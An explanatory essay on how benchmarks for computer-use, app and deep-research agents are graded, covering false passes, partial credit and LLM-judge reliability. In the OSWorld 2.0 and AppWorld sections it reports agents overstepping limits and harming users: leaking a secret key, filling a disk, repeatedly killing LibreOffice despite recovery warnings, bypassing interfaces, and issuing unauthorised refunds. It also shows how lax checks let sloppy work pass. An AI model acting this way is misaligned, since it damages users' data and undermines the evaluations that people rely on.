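The two measures generally rise together, but the agent with 59.2 percent accuracy follows the rules better than two agents that complete many more tasks. A company might well prefer an agent that sometimes fails to help over one that issues unauthorised refunds, but it couldn't make that choice from a single pass rate.

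Reading whole conversations takes people a long time, so developers often use LLM judges. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable these judges are. Several open models examined agents' work on τ-bench's retail tasks and a set of data-analysis tasks, and flagged each step that seemed to contain an error. Experienced data scientists then reviewed the flags, taking about 20 minutes per retail conversation.

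The reviewers agreed with the strongest judge on the location of an error in about 88 percent of cases, so roughly one flag in eight was a false alarm. They accepted the judge's explanation of the error in about 65 percent of cases. The reviewers looked only at steps that a judge had flagged, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the judges missed, and missed errors may matter more than false alarms for policy compliance.

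A judge also needs a policy that is clear enough to apply. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests agents on product returns where the shop's rules are deliberately ambiguous. Three experts reviewed the policy and 10 of the 40 tasks, including the product, its condition and the customer's reason for returning it. They judged whether each case was realistic and listed the outcomes the policy could support. τ-bench's designers revised their instructions until one outcome was left, but DRIP-R's tasks keep several, and people who know the policy decide which are defensible.

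## 2024: File, desktop and app tasks, and changes nobody asked for

τ-bench can compare whole databases because every booking sits in a known field of a known table. Files are messier. Suppose a user asks an agent to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One agent enters =SUM(B2:D2) in each row, another enters =B2+C2+D2, and another works out the totals itself and types in the numbers. All of the sheets show the same figures, but the files differ. Even two agents that type exactly the same thing will usually produce different files, because a modern spreadsheet file also stores the time of the last save. A grader that compared files byte for byte would reject nearly everything.

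Requests about files also leave a lot open, often including what to call a new file and where to put it. An agent may also do damage outside the new file, for example by writing a perfect report but deleting last year's to make room for it.

### Putting the 2024 invoices in one folder

Take the request "put the 2024 invoices in one folder", and suppose the user has these five files:

```
Downloads/inv_0312.pdf     invoice, 12 March 2024
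Work/invoice-june.pdf      invoice, 4 June 2024
Desktop/scan7.pdf          invoice, 20 November 2024
Work/invoice-dec23.pdf     invoice, 18 December 2023
Work/lease.pdf             not an invoice
```

The user didn't name the folder. A golden outcome would have to specify a name, but a list of checks can accept any name. The checks below identify each file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing the contents changes the hash, but renaming or moving the file doesn't.

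```
invoices = hashes of the three invoices from 2024
others   = paths and hashes of the other two files

1. one folder contains all three invoices and nothing else
2. each invoice exists only once
3. apart from the invoices, the files are exactly those in "others"
```

For comparison, the last column of this table shows a crude check that only looks for the three invoices in a folder called "Invoices 2024":

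| End state | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Verdict | Crude check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices moved to "Invoices 2024" | pass | pass | pass | **pass** | pass |
| Invoices moved to "Bills_2024" | pass | pass | pass | **pass** | fail |
| Invoices copied to "Invoices 2024", originals still in place | pass | fail | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Invoices moved to "Invoices 2024", lease.pdf deleted | pass | pass | fail | **fail** | pass |

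The crude check wrongly fails a run because of the folder's name and wrongly passes one that deleted the lease. The copies are harder to judge. "Put" suggests moving, but a careful agent might copy because copying can't lose anything, and a user who wants the folder for an accountant would be happy with copies. The author can drop check 2 and accept both, or change the instruction to "move".

The list of invoices is also a guess, because the user may count the December invoice as a 2024 one if they paid it in January. Check 1 also rejects an agent that combines the invoices into a single PDF, which some users would prefer.

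Check 3 is easy with five files. On a working computer, though, the browser updates its cache, the system writes logs, and the office software records which documents were open, so "nothing else changed" is never literally true. The task's author has to decide which parts of the disk to check, and the grader won't detect damage anywhere else.

### OSWorld: prepare, fetch, compare

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem with a real Ubuntu desktop. (These are not the Xie and Zhang who made TravelPlanner.) Its 369 tasks use ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP, and 101 of the tasks need more than one program. The agent controls the mouse and keyboard of a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state researchers can save and restore.

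Each task has a configuration file that sets out what happens before and after the agent's work:

1. **Prepare.** A script restores the saved machine, downloads the files for the task and opens the right programs, so that the agent starts in the middle of somebody's work.
2. **Tidy up.** When the agent stops, the script may save an open document or bring a window to the front.
3. **Fetch.** "Getter" functions copy the relevant things out of the machine, such as a spreadsheet, a browser setting or the text in a window. They can also download a reference file.
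4. **Compare.** An "evaluator" function takes what the getters found and returns a score, usually 0 or 1.

For the spreadsheet with the totals, a getter would fetch the agent's file and the reference file. The evaluator could then compare only the cell values, in which case all three agents would pass.

The tidying step is convenient but not neutral. If the script saves the spreadsheet, an agent that forgot to save it can still pass.

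Writing these checks was a lot of work because each program stores its data differently. To read account details from the email program Thunderbird, for example, Xie and colleagues had to decrypt them. They wrote 134 different evaluation functions, compared with five in WebArena by their count, and spent about two hours per task writing and testing the check.

Most of the checks test one thing. One task is to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in the browser. The getter fetches the browser's cookies, and the evaluator checks whether Amazon's are gone. If that is the whole condition, an agent that deletes every cookie also passes, even though this logs the user out of every other website.

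OSWorld also includes 30 infeasible tasks, mostly requests for features that a program has dropped or never had. The agent passes them by choosing a special action, FAIL. An agent that chose FAIL at the start of every task would score 8.1 percent. Xie and colleagues tested 26 combinations of a model and a way of showing it the screen, and only five scored higher. The best was GPT-4 with a text description of the screen, at 12.24 percent. Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36 percent of the tasks.

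### Three hundred problems, and some that remained

Xie and colleagues spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checking before releasing OSWorld. Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months on repairs. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, describes what they found in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

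Many of the problems were false fails of the kind that file tasks invite:

| Task | Acceptable work that the benchmark had not allowed for |
|---|---|
| Join two CSV files (plain-text tables) | Any sensible treatment of the second header row |
| Double-space the first two paragraphs | Leaving the empty line between them as it was |
| Calculate values in a spreadsheet | A different formula with the same result |
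| Change the background in VS Code, a code editor | Installing an extension (the benchmark had called the task infeasible) |

For tasks such as joining the CSV files, the team stored several reference results and gave full marks for matching any of them. For other tasks, it loosened the checks to allow small differences in colour, compare images by overall appearance, and ignore formatting such as dollar signs in a column of prices.

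Ignoring dollar signs is harmless if the task is to add up the prices, but not if the task is to format the column as currency.

Epoch AI later reviewed the 361 tasks that most evaluations use, a set that excludes eight tasks requiring a Google Drive account. One person inspected every task, and a second checked a random sample.

| Finding | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent can do the task with typed commands alone | about 15% |
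| Commands and scripts can replace much of the intended clicking | a further 30% |
| The task depends on live data from the web | about 10% |
| The task has a serious error | about 10% |
| The instruction has changed since the 2025 revision | about 10% |

The errors caused some checks to reject correct work and others to accept bad work. In one task, the user asks for cars to rent at Boston airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the check also requires pick-up and return at noon, which isn't in the instruction. In another, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The sheet starts at 260 percent, and the check accepts any lower figure, so an agent that zooms out to an unreadable 10 percent passes. A third task has the wrong answer stored, 24.93 instead of the 25.27 the reviewers calculated.

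Some tasks were hard mainly because they were vague. The reviewers disagreed about what it means to "align the first textbox" on a slide. It could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the "first textbox" is part of a group. One reviewer thought the task was hopeless, and the other guessed the intended reading. A good assistant needs to make such guesses, but a wrong guess is weak evidence about whether the agent can use presentation software.

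XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, reports that to keep scores comparable, the 2025 revision mainly changed the graders and edited instructions only where necessary. But Epoch AI, which reviewed the benchmark, found that most instructions had changed. If Epoch AI is right, some of the rise in scores since 2024 comes from clearer tasks.

Scores have risen a lot in any case. The best agent in XLANG Lab's July 2025 results completed 60.76 percent of the tasks. A year later, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies the official results, the top agent had reached 90.2 percent. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, working from screenshots without extra tools, scored 86.0 and 83.4 percent.

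The top agent therefore fails about 10 percent of the tasks, the same share that Epoch AI found to be broken. The failed tasks needn't be the broken ones, since some broken tasks are too easy to pass and the maintainers may have fixed others since. But as real failures become rarer, unfixed errors account for a growing share of the failures that remain.

They were already a noticeable share for weaker agents. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 57 attempts that OSWorld-Verified had marked as failures. In eight, the agent had done the task, and in two, the task was broken. One broken task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery.

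### AppWorld: what changed in the database

AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) simulates its apps, which makes it practical to check for unwanted changes. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training teams of small models, uses the benchmark and describes its design. The nine apps are modelled on everyday ones such as Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. The benchmark controls the database that holds all their data, so no cache or system log changes in the background. The agent writes code that calls the apps' functions. An average task involves 1.8 apps, 9.8 calls and about 50 lines of code.

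After an attempt, the grader compares the database with its starting state and runs hand-written tests on the differences. Some tests check for the changes the task requires. Others fail the agent for unwanted changes, which Trivedi and colleagues call collateral damage.

Suppose the task is "ask Ana, Ben and Chloe for $20 each on Venmo for last night's dinner". The tests might be:

```
1. there are exactly three new payment requests
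2. they are addressed to Ana, Ben and Chloe
3. each is for $20
4. nothing else in any app has changed
```

The agent can send the requests in any order and with any note, since no test checks the note. An agent that also asks Dan for $20 fails test 1. One that sends the right requests but then deletes the restaurant's email from Gmail fails test 4.

Comparing against a golden database, as τ-bench does, would also catch the deleted email, but the database would have to specify the note's exact text. In AppWorld, a task writer can protect everything by default and exempt the details that don't matter. This is the same idea as Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* from 1994, except that the grader applies it only to the end state.

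The author still has to know which changes are harmless. For example, if opening an email marks it as read, a strict test 4 would fail an agent for opening one to look up who came to dinner.

The benchmark has 750 tasks in 250 scenarios. Developers can use 165 for training and validation, 168 make up the normal test set, and 417 make up a harder test set with apps and functions that don't occur in training. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 49 percent of the normal tasks and about 30 percent of the harder ones.

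### Side effects on a full desktop

A test for unwanted changes works well when the damage is in a part of the database unrelated to the task, but it can miss damage within the work the user requested. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's successor to OSWorld, describes an agent that had to upload a software project to GitLab and also uploaded a file from the project folder that contained a secret key for an online service. Because every change was part of the upload, comparing the states before and after would show nothing out of place. To catch the mistake, someone has to anticipate it and write a check for secret keys.

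Another agent was mixing audio on a machine with about 398 MB of free disk space. It noticed how little space was left, downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway and filled the disk.

In AppWorld, an unwanted change fails the attempt. OSWorld 2.0 checks for such side effects on some of its tasks and publishes the findings in separate safety reports. Separate reports make sense when people disagree about how serious a side effect is, but a leaderboard usually shows one number, so an agent that leaks a key may keep its rank.

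XLANG Lab's researchers also looked for agents that forced their way past obstacles. In 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents read hidden data from inside an application in about 14 percent and bypassed the visible interface in about 33 percent. I wouldn't count all of these as misbehaviour, since editing a spreadsheet with a script also bypasses the interface, and many users would be glad of the speed. But one agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored the warnings about recovering documents, which could cause a user to lose work.

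### Gaia2: comparing actions and their timing

Gaia2, the successor to GAIA, grades the agent's actions rather than the final state of the environment. It came out in September 2025 with *ARE* (2025), which describes Meta's software for building simulated environments. Each task comes with a short list of reference actions. The grader compares this list with the agent's "write" actions, which change something, and ignores all "read" actions, such as searching emails.

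The comparison has several steps:

1. The agent must have used each write tool exactly as often as the reference does. If the reference sends one message and books one cab, so must the agent.
2. The grader pairs each reference action with one of the agent's. Details such as an account number must be identical, while an LLM judge decides whether free text is equivalent.
3. If a reference action depends on earlier ones, the agent must have done those first. The order of independent actions doesn't matter.
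4. For tasks with a time condition, the action must fall within a window around the right moment, which the grader measures from the action it depends on.

If any reference action has no partner, the attempt fails.

Consider the request "Text Priya my new address. If she hasn't replied after ten minutes, book a cab to her flat." Priya doesn't reply. An end-state check might look for a text with the address and one active booking to her flat. Here is how the two methods would judge some constructed attempts:

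| What the agent does | End-state check | Gaia2's method |
|---|---|---|
| Texts the address, waits ten minutes, books the cab | pass | pass |
| Reads 40 old messages first, then does the same | pass | pass |
| Texts the address and books the cab at once | pass | fail |
| Books a cab to the wrong street, cancels it, books the right one | pass | fail |
| Does everything correctly, but also texts "See you soon!" | pass | fail |

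The end-state check misses a real failure when the agent books the cab at once, before Priya has a chance to reply. It could catch this by comparing the times of the text and the booking, but only if its author had thought of that.

The cancelled cab is less clear, because it may have cost the user a fee. The extra text is probably a false fail. The rule on counting suits actions that nobody can take back, such as payments and messages, but it also penalizes an agent for correcting its own mistake.

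Comparing actions can also be more lenient than comparing states. Gaia2's environment changes while the agent works, and the agent doesn't cause every change. If a friend cancels a meeting mid-task, the final calendar may no longer match the golden one, even though the agent's actions are still right.

This is a compromise between Mind2Web, which compared every click with a recording, and WebArena, which ignored the steps the agent took. It works if each task has essentially one right set of changes, so the authors have to write tasks that way. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that the grader agreed with human labels on 98 percent of 450 attempts. Its precision was 0.99, so about one in a hundred of the attempts it passed was really a failure.

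### Credit for half the work

All of these graders can say that an attempt failed, but they mostly don't show how close it came. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which simulates a software company and gives agents the work of its employees, divides each task into checkpoints with point values. A program checks each one, with an LLM judge for results such as written reports. The score for a task is

score = ½ × (points earned / total points) + ½ × (1 if the agent earned every point, otherwise 0)

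In one task, the agent has to get JanusGraph, a database program, running as a server. It must download the code, build the program and start the server so that it answers requests over the web. Suppose these checkpoints are worth 1, 1 and 3 points:

| What the agent achieves | Points | Share of points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads the code | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Downloads and builds it | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
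| Gets the server running | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An unfinished task always scores less than half, however close the agent came.

The case for partial credit gets stronger as tasks get longer. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. Pass-or-fail scoring would give the same zero to an agent that did nothing and to one that completed an expense claim with one field wrong. OSWorld 2.0 therefore checks the end state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order.

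Partial credit also limits the harm from grader errors. Suppose each of 27 checkpoints wrongly rejects good work 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. A perfect agent would lose 1 percent of the available credit on average. But it would pass all 27 checks in only 76 percent of its attempts (0.99²⁷), so strict scoring would fail nearly a quarter of them.

The case against is that half-finished work may be worth nothing to the user, because nobody can use a database server that is built but not running. Half-finished work can even be worse than none. If an agent moves two of the three invoices and reports that it's done, the user may send an incomplete folder to the accountant.

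Partial credit can also change which agent looks better. The first two columns of figures here come from OSWorld 2.0's own tests with up to 500 steps, and the last applies TheAgentCompany's formula to them:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score | TheAgentCompany's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 31.3% |

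GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit but completes considerably fewer tasks. Someone who checks and finishes the agent's work might not care which model they use, but completed tasks matter more to someone who wants to hand over a task without checking it.

Checkpoints that describe steps instead of results can also make success depend on a single correct route again. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) uses LLM judges to check over 2,800 subgoals in more than 300 desktop tasks. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7 percent, compared with 83.4 percent on OSWorld, even though partial credit would normally raise a score. One possible reason is that agents reach the right end state without going through the expected steps, for example by running a script. If so, the lower score partly reflects how agents do the tasks, not whether they complete them. But Dong's aim is to find out where agents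 go wrong, such as by misplacing clicks or mistyping text, which an end state can't show.

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly since June 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported 72.6 percent for that model and 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Steel.dev's leaderboard, the 72.6 percent is a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Epoch AI defines the partial score as the average share of checkpoints an agent satisfies, which is different from the share of tasks it finishes.

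The leaderboard gives both figures for two other entries. Claude Fable 5.1 has a partial score of 77.9 percent and completed 41.7 percent of the tasks, while Simular's agent Sai has 73.0 and 28.25 percent. Anthropic modified some tasks and grading for its run, so the comparison is rough. Both agents earned about 62 percent of the credit on the tasks they didn't finish. Sai is only five points behind on partial credit, but a user would have to finish or redo about 72 percent of its tasks, compared with 58 percent of Fable's.

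## 2025: Research tasks without a single golden answer

Someone who writes a desktop task knows roughly what the finished file should contain, but someone who asks an agent to research a question often doesn't know what the answer should contain. Suppose a town council wants to know whether to replace its 20 diesel buses with electric ones. A good agent looks up prices, subsidies and other towns' experience, then writes a report of several thousand words. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer agents for this kind of work, which they call "deep research".

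No single version of that report can serve as the golden outcome, because two good versions may hardly share a sentence. A transport engineer and an accountant would disagree about what it must include. The subsidy may change a month after the benchmark's author writes the answer key. Even if the report gives the right price for a bus, the council can't check the figure if the cited page doesn't mention it.

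Benchmark designers responded in three ways. Some kept the short golden answer and looked for harder questions, some broke each task into small checks that a judge could decide one at a time, and some graded the whole report against a rubric. From the first approach to the third, the tasks become more like the council's and the verdicts become less certain.

### Questions built backwards

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers like GAIA's. *LakeQA* (2026), which introduces a later benchmark, reports that annotators wrote each question by starting from a known fact and adding conditions until that fact was the only answer. They checked that up to five simple searches didn't reveal it and that models including GPT-4 and OpenAI's deep research agent couldn't find it. If another person found the answer within ten minutes, the annotators added more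 conditions.

An annotator might start from the title of a paper about limpets and write a question asking for a paper published between 2004 and 2009 whose first author took a degree in Bergen, whose last author once played professional football, and which includes a photograph of a Welsh rock pool. Anyone who has the title can confirm these details in a few minutes, but finding the paper without it may mean going through hundreds of papers and their authors' biographies.

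The annotator knows that at least one paper fits the question. Checking that no other paper fits would take the same long search that makes the question hard, so some questions are likely to have a second correct answer.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to attach evidence to every question. A model with web search proposed sources for each condition in a question, and student annotators checked them. The team had no usable sources for 261 questions, and the annotators confirmed 830 of the other 1,005. An unconfirmed question may still be correct, since the annotators could give up after 20 minutes of extra searching.

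Even the confirmed questions contain errors. *FineVerify* (2026), which presents a method for checking an answer condition by condition, reports errors in 10 of 200 of them. Some questions contradicted their own answer or evidence, and others had a second answer that met every condition. The reviewers looked only at questions the method had flagged, so the error rate among the 200 is at least 5 percent.

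Chen and colleagues also replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. GPT-5 answered 55.9 percent of the questions correctly with keyword search and 70.1 percent with a modern search model. A score on the live web therefore depends partly on the search engine.

Steel.dev lists a score of 90.8 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, on questions that OpenAI chose 15 months earlier because its models failed them. At least some of the remaining failures are due to errors in the answer key, so the benchmark has little left to measure. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) keeps the format but makes the search harder. Fluent speakers of several languages wrote its questions from scratch, and some of the evidence is not text.

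None of this would help the council much. Like GAIA, BrowseComp never asks an agent to weigh conflicting evidence or write a report.

### Asking for the complete list

Many questions have several right answers, and the user wants all of them. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions. One asks for every country with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85 percent, according to World Bank data for 2023.

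The grader needs two measures for such a list. Precision is the share of the agent's items that are right, and recall is the share of the right items that the agent found. The main score, F1, combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Take the request "List the planets in the Solar System", for which the key has eight items:

| Agent's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
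|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight planets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| All eight and Pluto | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 | no |
| Seven planets and Pluto | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | no |
| Six planets | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | no |
| All eight and five dwarf planets | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.76 | no |

An ordinary average of precision and recall would score guessing too highly. An agent that listed 800 objects, including all eight planets, would have a precision of 0.01 and a recall of 1. The average is about 0.5, but F1 is 0.02.

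The choice between F1 and exact match can change a ranking. In Gupta and colleagues' results, GPT-5 gave exactly the right set for 59.4 percent of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for 56.6 percent, a gap within the margin of error. Gemini led on F1, 76.9 to 73.2. GPT-5 more often returned no correct items, which lowers F1 more than missing a single item does.

An incomplete answer key penalizes agents that give more complete answers. If the key for a question asking for the planets left out Neptune, an agent that listed all eight would lose precision, while one that also omitted Neptune would get full marks. Gupta and colleagues had three reviewers research each question without seeing the key, which should catch many such gaps.

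*CMASS* (2026), which describes a set of search tasks, explains that an author can be sure a list of answers is complete if a document gives the full list or its length, or if the candidates come from a fixed group and the author can check every one. The World Bank question meets the second condition because there are only about 200 countries. In other cases, the author can only search until nothing new turns up, which doesn't prove the list is complete.

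Answer keys for literature searches are even less reliable. *TaxoBench* (2026) compares the papers that agents find with those that experts cited. The best of the original seven agents found 20.9 percent of the experts' papers. Three newer agents reached at most 25.1 percent, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. An expert's bibliography does not include every relevant paper, so some of the papers counted as wrong may be relevant.

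### Mind2Web 2 and trees of checks

A council officer might ask for three electric buses on sale now, with prices and links. Many answers are acceptable, and they change from week to week, but the officer can say in advance what requirements any good answer must meet. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses this kind of task. It criticises BrowseComp for avoiding varied and changing answers, and so drifting away from what people really ask. Its 130 tasks, each with a separate grading script, took about 1,000 hours of work.

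Each script contains a tree of checks. A judge scores the checks at the ends of the branches 1 or 0 by answering simple questions, such as whether a cited page confirms a price. These scores determine the scores of the parent checks above them. If a critical check fails, its parent scores 0. If all the critical checks pass, the parent's score is the average of the non-critical ones, or 1 if there are none.

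Here is a small constructed tree for the request "Find a pottery class in Leeds on a Wednesday evening for under £40, and give me the address and the teacher's name":

```
Useful answer to the request
├── Wednesday evening, according to the cited page   critical
├── under £40, according to the cited page           critical
├── correct address                                  non-critical
└── correct teacher's name                           non-critical
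```

| Answer | Wednesday | Price | Address | Teacher | Tree score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |

Answer C describes a class on the wrong day, so its correct address is useless. A plain average, like the one in WebShop, would give C the same score as B. Less desirably, answer D names a suitable class but scores the same as C, because critical checks can only take credit away. An author who thinks D deserves some credit has to arrange the tree differently.

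Real trees are much larger, with 50 nodes on average and up to 603. Some checks also run in sequence. If an agent has to find a paper and then its first author's email address, the script checks the address only if the paper is correct.

The best agent in 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research, had an average score of 0.54 and fully completed 28 percent of the tasks. People completed 54 percent of a sample of 30 tasks. They had to open an average of 110 pages per task. One person mistakenly listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as an American institution.

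To test the judge, the designers had one person make the same checks on 30 answers to 15 tasks. The person and the judge agreed on 685 of 720 checks, or 95 percent. That person and an experienced developer of the grading scripts then reviewed the 35 disagreements. They decided that the person had been wrong in 27 and the judge in seven, and that the sources contradicted each other in one. By this count, the judge was 99 percent accurate, which is the figure the designers emphasise.

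The 95 percent figure is safer to rely on because the developer rechecked only the disagreements, so any mistake that the person and the judge shared still counts as correct. The study had only one evaluator, so it also can't measure how well people agree with one another. It does show that careful people make more mistakes than a model when checking hundreds of small claims.

### Answers that expire

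About 57 of Mind2Web 2's tasks depend explicitly on the date or on facts such as prices. A stored answer to these tasks would soon be wrong, so the judge compares the agent's statements with the pages the agent cites.

Gupta and colleagues put dates into the questions in DeepSearchQA, as GAIA had done. A date doesn't help if the source later revises its figures or disappears, as GAIA's outdated answers showed. According to *BlindToChange* (2026), a study of how agents handle changing information, the annotators of another benchmark, FreshQA, recheck the answers to a fixed set of questions every week. This keeps the answers current for as long as the checks continue.

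Often nobody updates a benchmark's answers when they go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that old question sets with outdated answers were still gaining popularity. Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each received over 1,000 citations in 2024.

Checking against live pages has its own problem, which is that the score depends on when the judge looks. *EverydayBench* (2026) measured this on 77 everyday online tasks by keeping the agents' answers fixed and judging them again later:

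| Time of judging | Average score |
|---|---|
| At first | 69.0% |
| After 20 days | 63.0% |
| After 30 days | 61.4% |

Prices, review counts and available dates had changed on the pages the agents cited, but the agents themselves had not done worse. A developer who judges one agent in May and another in June could mistake the effect of these changes for a difference of several points between the agents. When the judge evaluated all the agents at about the same time, their rankings stayed mostly stable.

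Not every subject changes this fast. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) took questions from October 2024 about LangChain, a programming library, and looked for supporting documents a year later. All but one question still had full support, although some of the relevant material had moved to the repositories of competing projects. The ranking of search models also barely changed.

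### DeepResearch Bench and the reference report

The council's original question, whether to replace the buses, suits neither a short answer nor a tree. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) grade whole reports on such questions. The benchmark's 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, cover 22 fields. They based the mix of topics on 44,019 real requests, and people with a doctorate or more than five years of experience proposed the tasks.

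An LLM judge, not the experts, writes the rubric for each task. It assigns weights to comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, and writes detailed criteria for each. The judge then scores the agent's report and a stored reference report side by side, because in trials it gave nearly everything high marks when it read reports one at a time.

Suppose the judge gives these scores out of 10 to a report about the buses:

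| Dimension | Weight | Agent's report | Reference report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7 | 8 |
| Depth | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |
| Following instructions | 0.20 | 9 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 8 |
| **Weighted score** | | **7.2** | **8.0** |

The final score is the agent's share of the two totals, 7.2/(7.2 + 8.0) = 0.47. A report as good as the reference gets 0.50, and a report with a perfect total of 10 would get only 0.56 against this reference.

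The top agent in 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Research, scored 48.9 out of 100, which on this scale means its reports were rated nearly as good as the reference reports. Gemini Deep Research also wrote the reference reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. The score is therefore about what one would expect from comparing a system with itself, and it's hard to tell how much a report gains from resembling Gemini's.

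A separate procedure checks the citations. A model extracts each statement in the report and its cited URL, removes duplicates and fetches the page. It then decides whether the page supports the statement. On 100 such pairs, the model agreed with 96 percent of people's "supported" verdicts and 92 percent of their "not supported" ones.

| Agent | Citations that support the statement | Supported statements per report |
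|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 41 |

By this measure, roughly one in five of Gemini's citations did not support the statement, though Gemini still produced over three times as many supported statements as Perplexity. The procedure doesn't check whether the cited page is reliable. It also ignores statements without a citation, so an agent could raise its percentage by leaving out doubtful citations.

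A 2026 successor, DeepResearch Bench II, has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria. A program extracted the criteria, and people spent more than 400 hours revising and reviewing them. The score is now the average share of criteria that an agent's report meets, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a research agent.

### ResearchRubrics and criteria written by people

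*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, about 26 per task, all written by people. For each task, one person wrote the task and its rubric, a second revised them with the first, and a third made a final review. The paper calls these people experts, meaning that they have a strong scientific or technical background and are good at designing tasks, not that they specialize in each topic.

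Every criterion has a weight between −5 and 5. The judge decides whether the report meets it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The score is the sum of weights times verdicts, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Here is a short constructed rubric for the buses:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares costs over the life of the buses | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Discusses range in winter | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
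| Mentions available subsidies | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Includes a summary table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends a bus that is no longer on sale | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| **Total** | 12 possible | | **4** |

The report scores 4/12, or 0.33. It would have scored 0.67 without the discontinued bus, which has a weight of −4. The author chose that weight, and with −1 the score would be 0.58. Sharma and colleagues give weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, to criteria they consider essential. Failing one of these doesn't automatically fail the report, whereas failing a critical check in Mind2Web 2 would.

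Reports by Gemini's agent scored highest, at 67.7 percent. On DeepResearch Bench, a score of 50 means that a report is as good as the reference, so the comparison that Sharma and colleagues draw with that benchmark doesn't hold. They cite leading systems' scores of below 50 percent there as evidence of a general weakness in such agents.

Nine annotators graded 303 reports for comparison with three LLM judges. Agreement was again measured by F1, this time averaged over the possible verdicts. It ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 when a criterion could only pass or fail, and from 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was allowed, evidently because the annotators and the LLM judges applied partial credit differently. Sharma and colleagues report that the judges fell 12 to 17 points short of the best agreement between people, which implies a human figure of nearly 0.9.

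Adding a short example to each criterion raised agreement by 1 to 3 points under pass-or-fail grading. Having a model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered agreement by about 20 points, probably because the new wording slightly changed what they required.

### When the experts disagree

Du and colleagues also tested their judge on a harder question, which of two reports is better overall. More than 70 annotators with a master's degree and knowledge of the field read reports from four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks, three annotators to a task. The judge picked the same report as the annotators' average in 71.3 percent of pairs, while the annotators agreed with one another in 68.4 percent.

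If two experts prefer different reports, any verdict contradicts one of them. Leaving ties aside, a grader that agreed with both experts whenever they agreed, and with one of them otherwise, would match an individual expert in 68.4 percent of pairs plus half of the remaining 31.6 percent. That comes to 84 percent, the highest score even a perfect grader could get against experts like these. If a study reports 95 percent agreement, its experts were probably given an easier question.

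Du and colleagues conclude that their judge agrees with experts more often than experts agree with each other. But they compared the judge with the average of three experts, which is more stable than any one expert's judgment. Suppose each expert independently picks the better report 80 percent of the time. Two experts then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of pairs of reports, almost exactly the measured rate. A fourth expert would match the majority of the other three on about 74 percent, slightly more often than the judge did. On this rough model, the judge is close to one ordinary expert, which is still useful.

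In the same study, the judge's average scores for the agents had a correlation of 0.995 with the annotators', but there were only four agents. For the correlations within tasks, the researchers dropped 13 of the 50 tasks because the annotators' scores for the same report varied more than the reports' scores did from one another. On the other 37, the average correlation was 0.60. The judge was therefore much better at ranking agents over many tasks than at ranking reports on one task, and it is unknown how well it did on the 13 excluded tasks.

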